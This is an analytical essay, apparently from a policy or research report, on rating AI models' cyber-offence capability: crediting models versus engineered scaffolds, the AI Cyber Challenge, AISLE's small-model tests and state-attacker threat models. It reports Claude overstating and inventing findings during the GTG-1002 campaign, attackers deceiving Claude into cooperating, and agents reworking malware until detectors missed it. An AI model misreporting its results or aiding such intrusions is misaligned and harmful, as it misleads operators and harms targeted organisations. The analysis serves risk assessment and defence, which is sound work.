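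"Directed at" replaces "trying" and doesn't require the model to have intentions. Evaluators can test for it by changing the question. The output should change when, and only when, the change matters to the task. If the user replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is following the instruction will still answer 57. Harding and Sharadin warn that this test is fairly coarse and that behaviour alone can't always show what a model is doing.

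The definition requires only that suitable background conditions exist, whatever resources it takes to create them. If six months of expert work produces tools with which a model reliably finds flaws, and its outputs are directed at finding flaws, then the model is able to find flaws. Similarly, a patient who reads a letter with glasses is the one reading it, even if an optician spent a long time making them.

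Those who credit the engineers can fairly reply that an ability is much less available if it takes six months to bring out than if it takes an afternoon. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about further training, suggesting that the amount of computing needed to bring out an ability could indicate how difficult it is to elicit. But this difficulty affects who can use the ability, which still belongs to the model.

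Whether the engineers deserve the credit depends largely on what their tools do. Some tools remove an obstacle. ARTEMIS's summaries, for example, keep the model from losing track of a long attack, but they add nothing to what the model has already discovered about the target. If the evaluators move the weakness to a different machine, the model's later steps should change accordingly. On the conditional analysis, success with these summaries is evidence of the model's own ability.

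Other tools supply the answer. The hand-written hints given to the very small model described earlier may have done so. Evaluators can test this by repairing the flaw a hint describes and leaving the hint in place. If the model still reports the flaw, it is repeating the hint. In that case whoever wrote the hint deserves the credit, and the argument for crediting the engineers is correct.

Much expert advice falls between these cases. A list of common programming mistakes contains security knowledge, but it doesn't reveal which mistake a particular program contains. A reasonable way to check whether the builders supplied the answers is to run the system on targets they have never seen. If it still succeeds, they can't have supplied the answers, although they may have supplied a good method for finding them.

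### When ordinary software finds the bug

The conditional analysis is harder to apply to a system in which conventional software finds the flaw and the language model helps. The best example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final using the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Some of these researchers had competed, including members of the winning team.

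Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system ran for about 143 hours, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scored projects contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written by hand so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

All seven systems used fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't need a language model. Teams earned points for producing an input that triggered a vulnerability, for patching it, for judging reports from other tools and for grouping related findings correctly.

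| Team | Points for triggering vulnerabilities | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The final score mostly measures defence. Triggering a vulnerability is the scored task closest to an attack, though crashing a program is far less than taking it over. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on that task, but its bug-finding relied on fuzzing and program analysis, with language models used only for supporting jobs such as writing the fuzzer's starting inputs, so its 70.1 points are weak evidence of what any language model can do.

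Engineering also explains much of the ranking. All the teams could buy access to commercial models, and about 94% of their model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. A system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. A rating of language models based on these final scores would therefore partly reflect how well the teams managed infrastructure such as disk space.

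To find out what the models contributed, researchers would have to remove them from the finalists' systems and rerun the competition. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this because of the cost and how much the systems differ. They did run fuzzing alone on the same vulnerabilities in favourable laboratory conditions, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per target, and pooled the results of three runs. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs accept only inputs that follow more complicated rules.

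Fuzzing alone missed 29 vulnerabilities. Together the seven finalists found 22 of them, and six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of these discoveries, since most teams had added them and few had improved the fuzzers themselves. Three teams used little more than basic fuzzing and language models to find bugs, and all three found several that fuzzing alone had missed. The models were most useful when a recent code change indicated where to look, or when an input had to follow a complicated format that the model could work out from the source code.

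That's a sensible inference, but 22 doesn't measure the models' contribution. The finalists' systems also contained other analysis tools, and a longer fuzzing run might have found some of the 22. The experiment can't show what a better model would have added, because nobody ran the same system with both an older and a newer model.

In six of the systems, a model wrote short programs that generated inputs, and the fuzzer varied those inputs until something crashed. The model's output was directed at writing valid inputs, so an evaluator using the conditional analysis can conclude that the model can write valid inputs and that the whole system can find the vulnerability, but can't work out how much of the discovery to credit to the model. Harding and Sharadin leave systems with language models as components to future work. They also distinguish "the model can do this" from "a user can do this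 with the model", and leave claims about users, which matter more for choosing safeguards, to another paper.

It's also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the experts. Fuzzing Brain, a small team that finished fourth, had language models write over 90% of its system's code. If a model writes most of the scaffold, the engineers' work no longer accounts for all the extra performance.

### Dividing the credit

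Suppose someone insists on a number. These invented scores show an old and a new model, each tested in a plain scaffold and in an engineered system:

| Score out of 100 (invented) | Plain scaffold | Engineered system |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 40 |
| New model | 15 | 70 |

Replacing the old model in the plain scaffold with the new model in the engineered system raises the score from 10 to 70, a gain of 60. If the model changes first, the score goes from 10 to 15 and then to 70, so the model gets 5 points of credit and the engineering gets 55. If the engineering comes first, the score goes from 10 to 40 and then to 70, so each gets 30.

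The order matters because, as in the earlier 20-task example, the new model helps more inside the engineered system than outside it. The size of this interaction is

70 − 40 − 15 + 10 = 25.

These 25 points appear only when the new model and the engineering are both present, so neither has a special claim to them.

The usual way to divide such gains is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of adding them. It comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on games with many players, and researchers now apply it to machine learning, as in *MinShap* (2026). Here there are only two orders, and the method splits the 25 shared points equally. The model gets (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points, and the engineering gets (55 + 30) / 2 = 42.5.

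An equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing about hacking makes it correct. The model's share also depends on the scale. Measured in points, it is about 29% of the gain. Measuring the gain in multiples is equally reasonable, and the new model multiplies the score by 1.5 in the plain scaffold and by 1.75 in the engineered system. Averaging over the two orders on this logarithmic scale gives the model about 25%.

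A developer can't use any of these numbers to decide who should have access to the new model. Someone who already has the engineered system, with the old model inside, goes from 40 to 70 and gains 30 points. Someone who has only the plain scaffold gains 5, and nobody gains 17.5. Similarly, when a government is thinking of restricting a chemical, the danger depends on what a buyer with a laboratory could make with it, and it would be odd to reduce the estimate of that danger by the chemist's share of the credit.

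The final score matters as well as the gain. Suppose the danger threshold on this test is a score of 60. The old model stays below it even in the engineered system, while the new model passes it. Even if the engineers deserve most of the credit for the 70 points, the new model can still be what takes the attacker over the threshold.

### What happens when only the model changes

If an engineered system's score reflected only the experts' skill, changing the model inside it would not affect the score. But in OpenAI's model-swap comparison, described earlier, GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol.

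In *GPT-5.5*, published by XBOW, Ziegler (2026) describes running the company's agents on open-source applications with known vulnerabilities. The agents missed 40% of the vulnerabilities with GPT-5, 18% with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also did better without the applications' source code than GPT-5 did with it.

These are a vendor's figures for its own platform, and Ziegler doesn't say whether XBOW improved its agents between the tests. GPT-5 had passed 79% of an XBOW benchmark in August 2025, which is hard to square with a 40% miss rate, so the company has probably changed either the test or how it counts. But the model still matters a great deal, at least in these two systems. The agents would have to have changed a lot to explain a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 10%, and OpenAI's comparison, which held the harness fixed, supports the same conclusion.

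A swap may also understate what a new model can do. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, because models respond differently to the same prompts. A system that engineers have tuned for one model may limit how well its replacement performs. A swap measures what someone gains by changing only the model, and an attacker who also adjusts the system could gain more.

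The engineers' side is right that some of the danger existed before the new model. In the invented example, the engineered system already scores 40 with the old model, and restricting the new model won't remove that danger. A developer that compared the new model's score of 70 with the system to the old model's plain score of 10 would greatly exaggerate what the release would change for someone who already had the system. But this is a reason to measure the 40 and subtract it from the 70. If the developer ignored the 70, it would have only the plain scores, 10 and 15, which don't show that the new model adds 30 points for someone using the system.

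The claim that a system's performance reflects its user's expertise also fails once the user can download the system. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, the AI Cyber Challenge required finalists to release their systems as open source. Running these systems isn't free or simple, because they were built for large cloud budgets, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to deter small teams. But someone who runs Atlantis doesn't need to be able to build it.

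### Small models on bugs that Mythos found

The argument for crediting the engineers would be much stronger if swapping the model made little difference, and the best evidence for that comes from the security company AISLE. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model, and reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort took some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. He concluded that a company's advantage in AI security comes from its system and the expertise built into it. AISLE runs such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

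All eight models found Anthropic's main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. GPT-OSS-120b solved the whole problem, Kimi K2 solved part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as robust. In a third test, which used harmless code that looks vulnerable, some small models beat much larger ones, but GPT-OSS-120b answered incorrectly.

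No model was best at everything, and size was a poor guide to which would succeed, a pattern Fort calls "jagged". If this pattern holds generally, a rating based on a few tests could easily put models in the wrong order.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after someone had given it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran the original and repaired versions three times each through six models:

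| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

This is almost exactly the test the conditional analysis recommends. A model that detects the flaw should change its answer once the flaw is repaired, but three of the models never did. A program that printed "vulnerable" every time would have got full marks on the original code. The models did better than that, since most of them correctly calculated how much space was left in the buffer before it overflowed. But in this test only GPT-OSS-120b reliably told the flawed code from the safe code.

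The more serious objection is that AISLE had already done much of the search by choosing the code. An operating system contains an enormous number of functions, and Fort gave the models the vulnerable one. He also told them that the data came from the network and that the sender controlled its length, which is a strong hint when the flaw is a failure to check the length. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum thread, compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw rather than finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also attributes the small models' success to detailed context and hints.

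*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested this objection on a vulnerability that Mythos had found. No model found it when given the whole file. They came closer when given only the function that contained it, but none identified it reliably. They became reliable once the prompt described how the vulnerability worked, which Semgrep believes AISLE's prompts did. The disagreement between Semgrep's results and Fort's shows that a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change the results.

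Fort acknowledged that his tests don't show that small models can find and exploit these flaws on their own, but he argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search for them. AISLE then built a scanner to do that with small models. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, could spot a kernel flaw more than 20 years old but couldn't reliably format its answer, so the engineers had to write a lot of software to read its output. Fort later claimed, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that the company had found more than 200 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities with widely available models or models derived from open ones.

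This record makes it plausible that a good system can find many vulnerabilities without the newest model, but it doesn't show that Mythos would add little to such a system. Fort writes that Anthropic's models didn't consistently beat the alternatives on the tasks that matter most to AISLE, but he gives no scores. XBOW gave scores that showed large differences between models, though its agents attack running applications, while AISLE's mainly read source code. To settle the question for AISLE's system, someone would have to fill in the same four-cell table by testing Mythos and a small model both in a plain scaffold and in AISLE's scanner.

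Suppose a small model needs AISLE's engineering to choose where to look, while Mythos can choose for itself with a much simpler scaffold. The engineers would then deserve a lot of credit for the small model's results. But Mythos would also be doing work that used to take engineers, so people without AISLE's expertise could get results that only companies like AISLE could get before. The same evidence would support both crediting the engineers and giving Mythos a higher cyber risk rating.

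AISLE's evidence is also thinnest on exploitation, which matters a great deal for ratings. Fort asked the small models how they would fit the FreeBSD attack into a space too small for it. Mythos had solved this by delivering the attack in pieces, which none of the small models suggested. Several proposed other solutions, which AISLE didn't test. Fort acknowledges that models like Mythos are better at this kind of invention, though he expects that access to tools would narrow the gap.

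### Rating systems separately from models

One way to credit the engineers would be to rate each engineered system separately, without changing the model's own rating. The usual argument for looking beyond the model comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without specifying where and how it will be used. For example, a phishing email is usually an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model writes the email without seeing the page, so it can't refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write ordinary ones too.

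*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted online, objects that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it. That seems right and is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They accept that training models to refuse some requests is useful, and that the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it.

Their essay is weaker support for leaving engineered performance out of a model's rating than it first appears. They recommend that testers stop asking whether someone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and instead find out what attackers could do with the best available AI. They suggest this may require building better hacking systems. They'd prefer outsiders to build them, because a developer that built a powerful one might discover that its model is dangerous in a way it can't fix. A developer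 also avoids that discovery if it leaves engineered systems out of its rating.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Musheno, want assessors to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. They cite a finding, from a framework they helped write, that open models posed low marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection. That finding is more than a year older than GPT-5, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about current models. The method is still useful, and in the invented example it gives 30 points for someone who already has the engineered system.

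Separate ratings for systems would be useful for some purposes. A company deciding whether to buy a penetration-testing platform needs to know what the platform can do, whichever model is inside. A system can also be safer than its model. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect content filter. The model keeps its ability, but nobody can use that ability through the filtered product. A regulator could reasonably put fewer restrictions on the product than on the bare model.

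But separate ratings can't replace the estimate of what others could build around the model. Attackers won't submit their systems for rating, and a developer can't rate a system it has never seen. Ratings for systems would also go out of date quickly. With 10 models and 20 systems there are 200 combinations, and each new model adds 20 more. A new model can be running in one of these systems before its public release, as GPT-5.5 was when XBOW tested it in its platform.

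The developer controls the model but has little control over other people's scaffolds, so giving the model a high rating based on someone else's system gives the developer no new way to stop an attacker.

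## The argument that ratings must assume a state attacker's engineering

A developer can't stop a foreign intelligence service from building a better scaffold, but it can choose its safeguards on the assumption that the service will build one. The argument for rating models this way has four steps:

1. Developers rate models in order to choose safeguards against severe harm.
2. Well-resourced states are among the attackers who could cause severe harm.
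3. These states can build engineered systems around a model, and they do.
4. A rating based on a plain scaffold leaves out what the model can do in such a system, so it leads the developer to choose safeguards that are too weak.

The claim about who could cause severe harm is fairly safe. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, cites a US government assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure.

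The last step has two gaps. A state might be almost as dangerous without the model, in which case the developer's safeguards would prevent little harm however strong they were. And a state might get past the stronger safeguards too.

### Planning for a capable adversary

Security engineers decide which adversary they want to stop, then assume it will use every resource it has. Similarly, a bank choosing a vault wants to know how long a skilled safe-breaker with good tools would need to open it, and learns very little from a cashier's failure to do so.

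RAND applied this principle to the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity categories, from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Each category includes all the abilities of those below it. The categories describe operations rather than attackers, so one government can run operations in several categories, and even the most advanced states seldom run one at OC5.

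RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and drew on interviews with experts to score how feasible each was for each category of attacker. The scores are for the most capable attacker in the category, not the typical one. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepared only for criminals would have no defence against them. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants its rating to cover states should test the model with the kind of system a state would build.

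States can afford to build engineered systems. According to RAND, North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations. Even the lower figure is more than 300 times the $1.2 million spent on computing in OpenAI's Linux experiment.

RAND also warns against judging what a state can do by the full cost of an attack. If an agency spends $500,000 developing a browser exploit and uses it in 50 operations, the development cost is $10,000 per operation. An agency can reuse a scaffold in the same way, so "months of engineering" is a smaller obstacle to a state than to someone planning a single attack.

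The principle of planning for a capable adversary doesn't specify which adversary a developer should choose. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes what it would take to protect AI techniques against each of the five categories, but explicitly leaves organisations to judge whether the protection is worth its cost. The principle therefore supports only a conditional conclusion: if states are in the developer's threat model, the developer should assume a state's engineering when it rates the model.

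### What state-linked attackers have built

The best-documented case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group whose campaign it detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

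The operators built a framework around Claude Code. It split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents, and kept track of progress over several days. Most of the tools were standard open-source penetration testing software, and the custom work went into connecting them to the model. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to exploitation and the choice of which data to take.

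Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the speed and volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it doesn't publish the calculation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times go with the shorter model times, people supplied only about 3% to 5% of the hours. But those minutes included the decisions that the rest of the work depended on, so hours aren't a good measure either.

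The share of the work that Claude did also doesn't measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group might have carried out much of the same campaign by hand, only more slowly. Anthropic writes that the framework let the group work at a scale typical of nation-state campaigns, but a state-sponsored group could presumably reach that scale already, in which case it mainly gained labour.

Other parts of the account are open to challenge. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders can't verify much of the account, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces of the intrusions. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities it described.

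GTG-1002 is good evidence that state-linked attackers build systems around models, but much weaker evidence that they build better systems than evaluators do. Anthropic doesn't report how long the framework took to build, and the framework, a set of standard tools connected to a commercial coding agent, may be no more elaborate than ARTEMIS. An evaluator could probably match it without a state's budget.

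Anthropic's next account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes more ambitious engineering. It covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage group, GTG-20006, that Anthropic links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, reworked the malware until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the automated workflows. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also reports Anthropic's finding that humans often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves.

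Another group, GTG-10007, used Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) in one month. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but it doesn't attribute the group to a government.

This case strengthens the argument but also makes it less specific to states. If undergraduates can build an automated system for finding flaws, a developer has reason to test with one whether or not it worries about state attackers. Anthropic similarly concludes from its cases as a whole that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that public frameworks now provide much of the scaffolding seen in GTG-1002. It also acknowledges that it picked its most notable cases,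 so they don't show how common such systems are.

Anthropic's evidence might miss the best state systems, because Anthropic can observe only the attackers who use its models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, notes that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Of those accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware but only 6.5% used it to help them move through compromised networks, so most of the recorded misuse was probably simpler than GTG-1002's. RAND reports a similar gap in cybersecurity generally. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

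None of the state-linked campaigns came close to what OpenAI counts as severe harm. Anthropic reports stolen mailboxes, identity records and drone designs. These are serious losses, but the cases show only that state-linked groups build AI systems for espionage. The claim that such systems could cause severe harm depends on what states could do if they chose to, and on how much the model would help them.

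### What a state gains from the model

One objection to this argument is that the attackers best able to engineer a system gain the least from the model inside it, because states already employ experts. RAND cites a remark by the director of the FBI that implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. If a model writes an exploit that one of them could have written anyway, the model has added little. A rating that assumes a state's engineering would therefore count abilities the state already had.

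As with marginal risk generally, the difference the model makes is what matters. Anthropic calls this uplift and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But it can't rerun the campaigns without Claude, so although its cases show what the attackers did, how much Claude added is a matter of judgement.

The main reply to the objection is that speed and scale can matter more than new skill. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences implicitly depend on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert hackers because they have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. A model can change this by speeding up the steps that normally have to wait for a specialist, even if it doesn't carry out the whole attack.

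Suppose a state has 100 specialists who each work 250 days a year, and each target takes 50 specialist-days. They can attack 500 targets a year. If a model cuts the work to 10 days per target, they can attack 2,500 without learning anything new. But if the model can't speed up 20 of the original 50 days of work, they can attack at most 1,250 targets a year, no matter how fast the rest becomes.

Irregular, which sells evaluations to AI developers, gives no figures for how far costs have fallen. Its argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, make a similar case about the shortage of skilled labour, but they consider an attacker who wants money and explicitly assume no nation-state capabilities. Such an attacker can profit from any of thousands of victims, whereas a spy agency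 that wants one ministry's files gains much less from being able to attack thousands of other organisations. For a state, scale matters most when the harm adds up across targets, as it would if the state tried to disrupt many power and water companies at once.

Experts probably also gain some new skill. Carlini used Claude Code to find Linux flaws, including one that expert reviewers had missed for 23 years.

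Even when the objection is right that experts gain least, it may be right only in relative terms. In this invented example, a novice and a state team each make 1,000 attempts:

| Attacker (invented) | Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative gain | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 5 times | 40 |
| State team | 40% | 50% | 1.25 times | 100 |

The model raises the novice's success rate fivefold and the state team's by only a quarter, yet it gives the state team more than twice as many additional successes. Each of the state team's successes would probably also do more damage, since states can attack better-defended and more important targets. A developer that wants to prevent harm should care about the additional successes and their damage, and the relative gain matters only for calculating them.

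### SaferAI's estimates for attackers of different skill

The most systematic attempt to estimate uplift for different attackers comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. It treats capability as only a source of risk and measures the risk itself as expected harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using RAND's five categories. For each kind of attack, they calculated

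expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The study divided an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step given success in the one before. It first estimated every quantity for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and published statistics. It then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench and from a second hacking benchmark, BountyBench. The study's "current" AI combined the best published results of late 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

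| Category | Kind of attack | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| OC2 | Data breach | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing and selling access to networks | Higher |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
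| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's capacity and the uplift, although the last row appears to strongly support the objection that states gain little. Sabotage by OC4 attackers became more likely or more damaging with AI, and it is closer to the severe harm that ratings are meant to prevent.

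The estimate for espionage is also very uncertain. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only the scenario of ransomware against small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight scenarios, including espionage, by playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario, where the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

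Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in espionage risk. The first is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would mislead operators and slow them down. The second is that all four quantities fell slightly, and the small falls compound when the quantities are multiplied. If each drops by 10%, for instance, the product drops by about 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

The other explanation is a side effect of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model works out the average from the lowest plausible value a, the most likely value m and the highest plausible value b:

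average = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI has a = 1, m = 10 and b = 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to about 10.8, so the estimated risk more than halves. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts did narrow their ranges this way.

A real state agency could also stop using AI that made its operations worse. The risk it poses might dip before it noticed the problem, but it would have no reason to keep using the AI after that. GTG-1002 kept using Claude on several targets at once despite the invented findings, which suggests that it found the model useful on balance. The espionage result probably means that the uplift from late-2025 AI was small rather than negative.

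Models have improved a great deal since then. Murray and colleagues also considered a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. They estimated that total risk would be significantly higher than with late-2025 AI, but that an espionage attack would be about as likely to succeed.

These estimates don't settle how much engineering a rating should assume, because they assume every attacker has the same AI. If states can get more out of a model than criminals can, the OC5 attacker should have a higher benchmark score than the OC1 attacker who uses the same model. The method could easily include this difference, since it already links risk to benchmark scores, but someone would first have to measure how much a state's engineering adds to the score. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defences don't improve. They advise against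 using their exact numbers to make decisions.

A cost-based method might suit state attackers better. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others that identifies the steps using at least a tenth of an attack's resources and estimates how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. For an agency that already has the skills, that reduction is most of the benefit of using a model.

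### How much engineering to assume

Unlimited engineering would make almost any model look dangerous, as the hand-written hints did for the very small model. A state with no limit on time or staff could build a system that did nearly all the work, put a weak model inside, and get excellent results. A rating that counted those results would place the weak model in the top level.

The natural reply is to limit the imagined attacker's budget. An evaluator can specify the experts, time and computing available to the attacker, then estimate what the model could do in a system built within those limits. RAND's categories offer a starting point. Choosing OC4 lets an evaluator assume a serious adversary without having to imagine everything a superpower might do in a decade.

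The budget limit has to include what the attacker already owns, because attackers can reuse it, as RAND describes. An agency with a stock of exploits and a finished scaffold can do more with $100,000 than a new group can with $1 million. A budget that counts only new spending would make the agency look weaker than it is.

An evaluator can't tell from a budget alone whether the danger comes from the model or the system around it, and so still needs to swap in another model or run the system without one. If an OC4-style system solves 60 tasks with a weak model and 58 with no model, the weak model adds 2 tasks and doesn't deserve a high rating. If the system solves 90 with a strong model, that model adds 32. The objection that unlimited engineering makes every model look dangerous is a good argument against counting a system's total score, but a much weaker one against a rating that subtracts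 what the attacker could do without the model.

No developer will spend a state's budget on an evaluation, so the evaluator has to build a smaller system and estimate how much more a state's system could do. Documented attacks help set a minimum for the smaller system. GTG-1002's framework consisted mostly of standard tools, and a developer that tests with anything simpler is assuming a weaker attacker than one Anthropic has already caught.

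### What a higher rating would change

A state might avoid the safeguards that a rating triggers. If it stole the weights, it could run the model without any monitoring and train it to stop refusing. It could also distill the model by training a new one on its answers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models. Anthropic says the largest such operation it has measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The accused are AI companies, but a state hacking agency could use the resulting models.

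How much a higher rating would help therefore depends on how the state gets the model and on which safeguard the rating triggers:

| Safeguard | Against a state using accounts | Against a state trying to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Slows it down | Doesn't help once it has the weights |
| Monitoring and banning accounts | Can end an operation that has already begun | Doesn't help once it has the weights |
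| Limiting access to vetted users | Forces it to steal or fake a vetted identity | Doesn't prevent theft |
| Stronger security during development | Has little effect | Makes theft harder |

The documented state-linked groups accessed models through accounts. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to cooperate by deceiving it about the purpose of the work, and they were eventually detected only because the attack was sustained. Anthropic banned their accounts as it found them, but it had already missed some successful intrusions. A higher rating could plausibly have made a difference against attackers like these, for example by requiring closer monitoring or limiting who could use the model for long automated tasks.

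There is some evidence that tighter limits work. All the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 account involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. A criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and a criminal group's failure is weak evidence of what a state could do.

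Theft is a more serious challenge, but it isn't a good reason to leave state engineering out of the rating. A developer that tests its model only in a plain scaffold, and so rates it too low, will protect the weights less carefully. A state that steals them can then take its time building a better system. Stronger security has to be in place before a theft, which is a reason to get the rating right while the model is still in development.

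Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of AI techniques, conclude that the two highest security levels would probably change how an organisation works from day to day and might require help from the government. A developer might give its model the right rating and still be unable to provide the protection it calls for against a determined state. In that case, the rating would mainly help by gaining time and showing the government that the developer needs help.

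A higher rating would change very little for a state that already has an equally good model. The uplift for that state is only the difference between the two models, which could be close to zero, and the developer can't reduce the danger by changing its model. In that case, the state-attacker argument is a poor reason for restrictions, though they may still be worthwhile against states and criminals that have nothing comparable.

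### What over-rating costs

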